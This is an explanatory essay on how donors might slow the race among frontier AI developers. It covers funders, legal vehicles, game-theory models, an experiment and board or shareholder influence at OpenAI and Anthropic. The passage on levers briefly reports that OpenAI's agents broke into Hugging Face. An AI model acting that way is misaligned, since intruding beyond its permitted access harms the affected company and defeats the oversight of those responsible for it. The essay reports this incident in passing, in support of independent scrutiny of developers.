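# How philanthropy might slow the race to build dangerous AI

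## Who the donors are and what an AI race is

Some wealthy people and foundations give money in the hope that the companies building the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier developers, will compete less on speed. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The donors worry that a company under pressure from its rivals will test too little, and then release or lose control of a system that does harm on a very large scale. Donors cannot order a company to wait, but they can pay for things that change what it gains or loses by going faster. Each such way of spending donated money is a funding lever.

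### What makes it a race

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or country moves faster than it would choose to if its rivals moved slowly. A company in a race would slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. A company that would build just as fast without competition isn't racing in this sense, and no agreement with rivals would persuade it to wait.

Such a company may still speed up because winning the race can bring profit, market share or power. Making a system safer takes time and money and lowers its performance, and the careful developer bears the whole burden. A catastrophe, though, would harm every developer and the public, whoever caused it. One company's caution reduces that risk only a little while the others carry on, and it may let one of them win the race. So a developer can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still keep hurrying. Cari Tuna, one of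 the main donors in the field, told Forbes India that the sums going into AI create "immense competitive pressure", and that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two frontier AI developers suggested that slower progress might be better but would depend on other developers too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, was five to ten years away. According to the Forum's machine-made transcript, he thought a "slightly slower pace" than even that might be good, so that society could get the change right, but said it would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought one to two years possible, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*,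 pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

He then distinguished the race with China from the race between AI companies. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" the two of them could work that out. Later in 2026 they took at least a verbal step toward this. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, welcomed the news that Amodei, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed to "pace the frontier", but called it one step on a long road.

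In another Davos interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. A chief executive risks little by favouring a slowdown on a condition he expects nobody to meet, so these remarks are weak evidence of what either man would do if it were met. They are better evidence that both men see their rivals as the obstacle.

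In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Shakeel Hashim called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version of that game, each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, which fits Amodei's emphasis on enforcement. Hassabis's answer to Chang describes an easier problem, in which he would stop if the others did and good assurances might be enough. Which problem it is matters to donors because assurance and enforcement cost very different amounts.

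When countries race, security is also at stake, and not knowing what the other side is doing causes more of the harm. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* describes two nations. Nation A wants to deploy powerful AI as soon as possible, while Nation B would rather test carefully. If B suspects that A is about to deploy something unsafe, B may drop its own precautions and rush to build a system that can rival or stop it. Even two careful nations can end up rushing if each believes that the other is. This is a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps alarm another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe than before.

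The Cold War provides two precedents for an AI race. In the 1950s, American experts feared that the Soviets had a large stockpile of intercontinental missiles and led a sprint to build their own. According to Founders Pledge, the Soviets had four when the sprint began and the Americans had about forty. Later, Soviet leaders thought President Nixon's public renunciation of biological weapons was a ploy, so they kept up the largest biological weapons programme in history even though the United States was not competing.

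Founders Pledge concedes that AI, unlike missiles, is a general-purpose technology. This makes a purely diplomatic solution less likely to work, because companies would keep competing for customers even if both governments felt completely safe.

### The donors

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace giving aimed at catastrophic AI risk to a few private donors around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of very capable AI, but it turned to the dangers in 2005. The field focused mainly on technical research for years. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, funders shifted much of their attention to policy, and part of the field joined calls for a pause. Many of the people involved came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation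 to look for the most effective ways to help others.

The main funders over that period have been Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Observer, their private foundation, Good Ventures, holds and distributes the money, while a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, researches and recommends the grants. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in grants for AI risk by 2023. Tuna does not oppose AI. She compares it to nuclear energy, which she thinks the United States regulated almost out of existence after accidents that more thoughtful early rules could have prevented.

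Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. He does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of him and a few other donors.

The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, when it was new, and in 2023 it published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation of these networks, describes Tallinn as founder and leader of both the institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Campos and Schiff name Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, as a co-founder of the institute, so it is safer to treat Tallinn as one of several people behind it.

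Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy work largely with other people's money. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of the proceeds of their companies to charity, and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has supported unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Longview advises wealthy donors and makes grants from its own funds. The Stanford Review reports that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency businessman now in prison for fraud. It also reports that Page Hedley, a former Longview director, went on to Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that gave organisational support to a July 2026 letter in which employees of frontier developers asked the government to slow automated AI development.

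In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon, committed $500 million over five years. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Slowing AI development is not one of them. However, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, rejects the "arms race" story because he says it makes people ask "who can win first" instead of how AI can serve humanity, and he wants foundations to pay for international cooperation. The coalition is therefore a possible ally for donors who want developers to slow down, but its $500 million should not be counted as money for that purpose.

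The newest donors got their money from the AI race. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). It lists three initial programmes, on life sciences, civil society and "AI Resilience", by which it means practical technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's safety team, joined the foundation's board.

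Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that pledge at about $112 billion, based on the price of Anthropic's stock-market debut. The founders set up the company as a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose alongside profit. The company also matches the shares its employees give away. Many of those employees are only prospective donors for now, because they cannot sell or donate most of their stock until the spring after the debut, and outsiders can only guess at their priorities.

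### What each legal vehicle may pay for

In the United States, the legal form of a donor's organisation determines which methods of influence it may use. Two of these forms are named after sections of the tax code.

| Vehicle | May pay for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity, including private foundations | Research, testing, education and expert meetings; for public charities, some lobbying | May not support or oppose candidates; private foundations face a penalty tax on most lobbying |
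| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited lobbying for its cause, and some election spending | Elections may not be its main activity; donors get no charitable tax deduction |
| Super PAC (a political committee) | Unlimited spending on elections | May not give to candidates or coordinate with them; must disclose its donors |
| Investment held for charitable ends | Shares in a company, with the gains going to charity | The gains depend on the company's success |

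The ban on supporting candidates covers the OpenAI Foundation, which, as La Nación notes, may not make any political gifts. A billionaire who wants to sway an election has to use personal money, and federal law caps what any one person may give a candidate directly. People of ordinary means can therefore still help. Alexander writes that large donors have "most of the obvious things covered" in AI safety, but that some partisan groups, and especially candidates, cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

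Money can also pass through several organizations in turn. The Stanford Review reports that Anthropic gave money to a 501(c)(4) called Public First, which then gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC. It also reports that Anthropic is Public First's primary funder. Anthropic confirms giving to Public First Action and describes the gift as a way to draw attention to the debate over AI policy. The claims about the PAC and the primary funder rest on the Stanford Review's account.

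An investment held for charitable ends works differently from a grant. Moskovitz put money into Anthropic in 2021. Early in 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle to direct any large return back into philanthropy and, as Tuna told Forbes India, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Owning shares this way need not slow the AI race. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that part of the proceeds will go to a charity that buys mosquito nets.

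A company's own political spending differs from philanthropy, even when the company and a donor back the same bill. A philanthropist gives money away for a public purpose and, at least in principle, has no business interest in the result, while a company is paying to shape rules it will have to follow. Technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025, by Transformer's count, including $26.29 million by Meta and $3 million by OpenAI. In explaining its gift to Public First Action, Anthropic calls for tighter controls on chip exports to keep America's lead in AI. Such controls might slow Chinese developers, but they would also help Anthropic, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive matters. A single company can also be involved in both kinds of giving. Anthropic says its new Public Benefit Fund, which is to receive 5% of its shares, will make no political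 donations, but the company itself has already paid for advocacy.

### The levers

One donor often pulls several levers at once. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported. Through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* it is also looking for people to found new safety organisations, and Alexander reports offers of up to $20 million to build one at scale. The first grant pays for outside scrutiny and the second for cheaper safety. The main levers are these:

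- Donors back safety-minded developers, so that a company more worried about the shared hazard is in or near the lead.
- They pay for lobbying and elections to win a common rule, a limit that binds all competing developers at once, so that obeying it costs nobody ground.
- They sponsor track 2 diplomacy, unofficial talks between experts or retired officials of different countries, so that governments have less cause to assume the worst about each other's progress.
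- They fund verification, methods for checking that others are keeping an agreed limit, so that a developer can slow down without relying on trust.
- They pay for independent tests, so that a developer which hurries out a dangerous system runs a greater risk of exposure.
- They support public ratings, campaigns and organising among staff, so that haste costs a developer customers, employees or goodwill.
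- They finance safety research, prizes and insurance, so that caution takes less time and money.

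## When a developer gains by slowing down

Donors can try to change what a developer gains from speed or what it expects its rivals to do. An invented example with illustrative numbers helps show when each kind of change is enough.

### When haste always pays

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be Fast or Careful. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both are Careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, so each expects 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If only one is Fast, it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 15%. The Fast developer then expects 0.85 × 80 = 68, and the Careful one 0.85 × 20 = 17. If both are Fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 25%, so each expects 0.75 × 50 = 37.5.

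| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is Careful | 47.5 | 17 |
| It is Fast | 68 | 37.5 |

A developer that chooses Fast gets 68 instead of 47.5 if its rival chooses Careful, and 37.5 instead of 17 if its rival chooses Fast. The gain is 20.5 in both cases, so Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense, since both developers choose Fast and get 37.5 each, when both choosing Careful would have given them 47.5 each and a fifth of the risk.

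A penalty on Fast reverses the choice if it is certain to be applied and exceeds 20.5. If a regulator catches only half of the developers that choose Fast, the penalty must exceed 41.

A larger loss from catastrophe can also make slowing down the better choice. So far we have assumed that in a catastrophe developers lose only the prize they hoped for, but they could also lose things they already have, such as an existing business or their own lives. Being Fast adds ten percentage points of risk whatever the rival does, so it adds a tenth of any such extra loss to a developer's expected losses. That tenth outweighs the gain of 20.5 from being Fast once the extra loss exceeds 205, about twice the whole prize.

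Sharing the prize can also make slowing down the better choice. Suppose the loser receives 40 and the winner 60. A lone Fast developer now expects 0.85 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40), or 47.6, almost exactly what it would get by being Careful. If the loser's share is slightly above 40%, a developer does better by being Careful, whether its rival is Fast or Careful.

If a donor makes AI less profitable by shrinking the prize, the other measures don't need to be as strong, but the developer's choice does not change without them. If the prize falls from 100 to 50, every figure in the table halves, and so does the gain from being Fast. A penalty of 10.25 is then enough, which may be much easier for a legislature to pass. With no penalty, the developer still does better by being Fast.

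### When trust is enough

Now suppose speed brings a smaller advantage and more danger. A lone Fast developer wins only 60% of the time and raises the risk to 25%. If both are Fast, the risk is 35%.

| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is Careful | 47.5 | 30 |
| It is Fast | 45 | 32.5 |

Careful is now better than Fast by 2.5 if the rival is Careful, and worse by 2.5 if the rival is Fast. So a developer does better by being Careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be Careful too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

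Unofficial talks, inspections and other ways of building trust can be enough in the second case. In the first, they don't work by themselves, because a developer certain that its rival was Careful would still get 68 by choosing Fast and only 47.5 by choosing Careful. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine, liability for damage or a shared prize. Changing the payoffs can also reduce the need for trust. In the second case, a penalty of 1 on Fast lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 50% to 30%, and a penalty above 2.5 makes that confidence unnecessary. Inspections can change payoffs as well as beliefs if somebody will punish developers for what the inspectors find.

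*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the real race is probably of the second kind. In its model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If either builds, there is some probability p of doom for both. When its rival pauses, a side prefers to pause too if p exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of doom. That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

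The result depends heavily on the essay's assumption that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. A side that joins a race already under way then adds no danger and may as well try to win, so trust matters at every level of risk above the threshold. In the first example here, by contrast, each developer's haste adds to the danger, and a large enough loss makes Careful the better choice even against a Fast rival. In reply to a comment, the essay's author agrees that something similar happens if a losing side's AI could also cause the catastrophe.

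Another commenter pointed out that a leader might expect winning to let them live almost forever. For such a person, W could be enormous and the threshold could be much higher than 10%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Whether that is high enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt depends on how much they value winning, which outsiders can't measure.

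### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), introduced the argument that developers may race even though a disaster would ruin them all. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between zero and a maximum µ, then chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, every team gets zero.

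A successful team gets a payoff of 1, and a team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − e. Here e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins. When nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each apply half of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. Much as with the 40% share above, a team that does tolerably well even if it loses has less reason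 to gamble.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information made the race more dangerous. In the same two-team case, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill, or if both teams know everyone's skill. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take chances, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. If that held in general, donors who pay for more openness among developers could be doing harm.

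Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by letting the firms react to each other over time. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop whenever they like. A safety level, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capabilities exceed that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

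Racing is the only stable pattern when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In pacing, firms that are tied hold back near the safety level, and one that falls behind may catch up. In between, both patterns are stable, so firms follow whichever one they expect from each other. That middle range resembles the stag hunt, and a donor who can change expectations can help most there. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing, though even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race if the danger is low enough.

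Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. A firm that can hide a new system until release can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so breaking the truce becomes more tempting. The two results differ because Armstrong and his co-authors have each team choose its level of safety once, so knowing a rival's strength only tells a team how much it needs to gamble. In the later model, firms keep watching each other and can respond when a rival speeds up. Developers that release several systems a year seem closer to the later model, except perhaps in a final sprint where a single lead decides the outcome. For donors, this means openness helps most when a developer can still respond to what it learns.

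### How much speed competition adds

Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making AI more capable. Each lab uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

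Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs the labs' exposure to dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning that prize over a rival by 2.5.

Gan compares three labs that each choose their own research share with the same labs under a common rule, which sets the one share that is best for the three jointly. The calculation excludes losses to the public.

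| Situation in the model | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap comes from what each lab counts when it considers waiting another month. Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over the whole period, and calculates how much of it a month's delay must remove to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which reflects only the labs' impatience for their profits. A lab acting alone has a threshold of 0.75%, because it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds and ignores the two thirds that falls on its rivals' stakes. The chance of taking the prize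 adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

Much of this result comes from the model's assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability, then set the pull of the prize at whatever strength would make them do so, so the model isn't independent evidence that the prize is powerful. The model shows only that if labs know the danger is that great and still race that fast, impatience and the harm to rivals are far too weak to explain it.

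How much of the extra risk comes from the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize's effect first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first have to count all the danger they create, removing the prize's effect closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the three figures drop to 69%, 20% and 44%.

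Other changes to the assumptions don't change the direction of the result, but some change its size. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84. If it lasts less than about 13 months, spending 50% of compute on capability is not a stable choice however strong the prize is, and with the prize at its original strength, labs go up to 95%, the most the model allows. Two labs race less hard than three, with 11% of compute on capability and a 53% risk, while four or five labs go up to the 95% limit. Gan also has each lab keep one research share for the whole period and fixes its spending on safety, so the labs cannot respond to each other month by month as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do.

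In one of these tests, reducing the prize from half to a quarter of what the industry stands to gain cuts research from 50% to about 8%, and the risk from 75% to 49%. This is consistent with the worked example, though it seems at first to contradict it, because Gan's labs keep a basic value whoever wins. Shrinking the prize while that value stays the same is like raising the loser's share, which did reverse the choice in the example.

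Restraint by one lab does much less than a common rule. When one of the three slows to 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. Safety requirements alone don't stop the race either. If every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety, the labs would raise the share they use for capability to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

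Gan also finds, more surprisingly, that complete openness would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its work added. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

The most practical figure may be the one for a common rule that allows at most a year's delay. It leaves a 47% risk, which is far better than 75%. The 69-month result requires labs to nearly stop capability research and wait for years. Even in the model, then, a slowdown that a legislature might conceivably pass achieves only part of the possible reduction in risk.

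### How people race in an experiment

Modellers assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a race. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the study. They recruited 471 people online and used data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs, for the main analysis.

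Each player played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round. A player who chose it against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units, while the rival earned 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever had gone furthest won a bonus of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

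The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see their own risk on screen as they played.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The researchers also expected a player's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group afterwards. It played Unsafe more than the other two groups, a small-to-moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

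The better-known findings come from looking through the data afterwards. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe was more likely to choose it too, with odds about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main analyses. That fits the second example, in which a developer that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too. But the effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the model that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of it may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions to the last round.

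The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, being ahead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead made choosing it again slightly more likely. The experiment does not establish that "falling behind drives unsafe development", though it is a reasonable idea for a new experiment to test.

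The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when their haste endangers everybody. A game played for small sums over nine or ten rounds is also very different from a company's decision. Even so, the group at the 90% level chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who chose it in every round would each lose everything nine times out of ten.

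### Bad incentives or ignorance

Some people doubt that incentives are the problem. In its report on advanced AI, Founders Pledge compares AI companies to chemical firms that profit while polluting rivers and leave society to bear the cost, which economists call an externality. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this cannot be right for an existential risk, because developers would die along with everyone else. Fully informed and rational developers might have no reason to race dangerously. If they do so anyway, the commenter argued, it is because nobody can easily predict what widely deployed AI will do. That would call for research into the consequences rather than the tax on AI development that an externality might justify.

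Sharing the danger does not by itself remove the incentive to race, even when nobody is misinformed. In the first worked example, both developers know all the odds and would lose everything in a catastrophe, yet both choose Fast. The teams in Armstrong's model also get zero from a disaster and still cut safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race even when reaching artificial general intelligence would on average leave them worse off. It also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

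Developers also bear only part of the harm. Suppose that in the first example, the public would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, on top of what the developers lose. By rushing, one developer would gain 20.5 and add 200 to the public's expected losses. A developer that cared only about its own payoff would still rush. A company's leaders may well fear for their own lives, but they would be weighing only a few lives and fortunes against the prize they could win.

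The gap is clearer for disasters that fall short of extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The experts named developers and governments as most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and users and the general public as most exposed. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a developer's leaders could easily survive either. The survey collected opinions about who would suffer and did not observe how developers decide.

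The commenter's case is stronger when the danger is great. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the hazard is high enough, pacing is the only stable outcome, even for firms that care only about profit. Developers in that position would race only if they were wrong about the danger or about each other.

Suppose a developer in the worked examples wrongly believes that haste adds no danger, so that the risk stays at 5% whatever anyone does. In the first example, it thinks it gains 28.5 by being Fast. Learning the true odds cuts that gain to 20.5, so it stays Fast. In the second example, it thinks it gains 9.5. Learning the true odds turns that into a loss of 2.5 against a Careful rival, so it will slow down if it trusts the rival to do the same. Research into the dangers of AI can therefore change a developer's choice, but only if haste adds enough danger to outweigh the advantage of speed.

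Even then, the experiment gives a little reason for doubt, since its players could see their risk and were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

Ignorance of the danger could also explain some of what Gan attributes to the prize. The calculation assumes that labs know the danger. If the true chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, Gan's three labs would spend at least half their compute on capability research even if arriving first won them nothing. They would do the same if they merely believed the chance was that low. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although those questions did not assume a full-speed race. If developers hold such a view, a donor may do best to fund better evidence about the danger first. That evidence could also show that the developers are right, in which case there would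 be much less reason to pay for a slowdown.

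## Backing safety-minded developers and owning part of them

Some donors have tried to change the race by helping a developer that takes the danger seriously reach the frontier. They expected rivals to copy the standards it set. They also hoped that a funder with a board seat or shareholder votes could restrain the company when commercial pressure grew.

How much a careful developer can achieve depends on the game it is in. In the stag-hunt example, a rival that knows the developer is Careful has a reason to be Careful too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the developer's caution only makes it easier for the rival to win.

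Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, set out the case at length in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It wanted to get close to the few organisations already trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought these organisations could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable and shape the policy debate. It also thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, they would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits.

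Jaan Tallinn described a simpler aim in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." If a developer will raise the money anyway, Tallinn would rather it came from someone who worries about the result.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI, then a non-profit, had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger, unrestricted grant of $30 million over three years, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

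Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. OpenAI announced that this left Karnofsky as one of four directors, alongside Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. With one vote in four, he could argue for caution but not impose it.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought Open Philanthropy had made a bad bargain. By his count, the grant was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined, but OpenAI had other large backers. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was the endorsement of a leading safety funder.

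Little is known about what Karnofsky did with his board seat. The funders say he pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is hard to show what any one director changed. He stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By then OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, and some of its most safety-minded staff had left to found Anthropic, where Karnofsky later went to work. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the funders have not publicly identified any.

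### Shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. In 2021 their new company raised $124 million in a round that Tallinn led and Dustin Moskovitz joined (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). This time the donors got shares, and Tallinn also had some influence over the board. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy, rather than taking one himself. Muehlhauser served until 2024.

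Within two years Tallinn had decided that "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic was more careful than any other developer he had seen, and he told Semafor that it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. He did not say that investors had caused this restraint. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so the delay probably lost Anthropic an early lead and did little to slow the race.

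Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and the other developers he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. By then Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power that any developer may use to train a model. Such a cap would apply to every developer, which no investor can achieve by owning part of one company.

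Anthropic announced that Sam Bankman-Fried led its next funding round, in which his company FTX invested $500 million. FTX's shares carried no votes. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake in stages during 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers. Although Bankman-Fried had worried about AI, he could not ensure that the shares went to owners who shared his concern.

### When OpenAI's board fired Altman

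OpenAI's non-profit board had a much stronger right than any of these investors, because it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, had once worked at Open Philanthropy, but the funder's own representative had left the board two years earlier, and the funder had no formal say in the decision.

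Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law, said the employees revolted because they "all have an interest in the for-profit". In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, she added that OpenAI had moved the non-profit's staff into the business, so few people were left to stand up for the non-profit.

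The crisis shows how displacement can defeat a legal right. Displacement is the loss of a slowdown's effect when rivals take over a developer's work, staff or customers. The directors could fire Altman, but they could not stop the staff from rebuilding the company somewhere else. A donor with a seat on that board would have faced the same threat. The crisis does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous release, because the directors complained about Altman's candour and not about a particular unsafe system.

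### What the OpenAI Foundation can still do

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. More than 60 organisations formed a coalition to protect the charity's assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also objected, and in October 2025 they accepted a different plan. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and several rights that matter more for safety.

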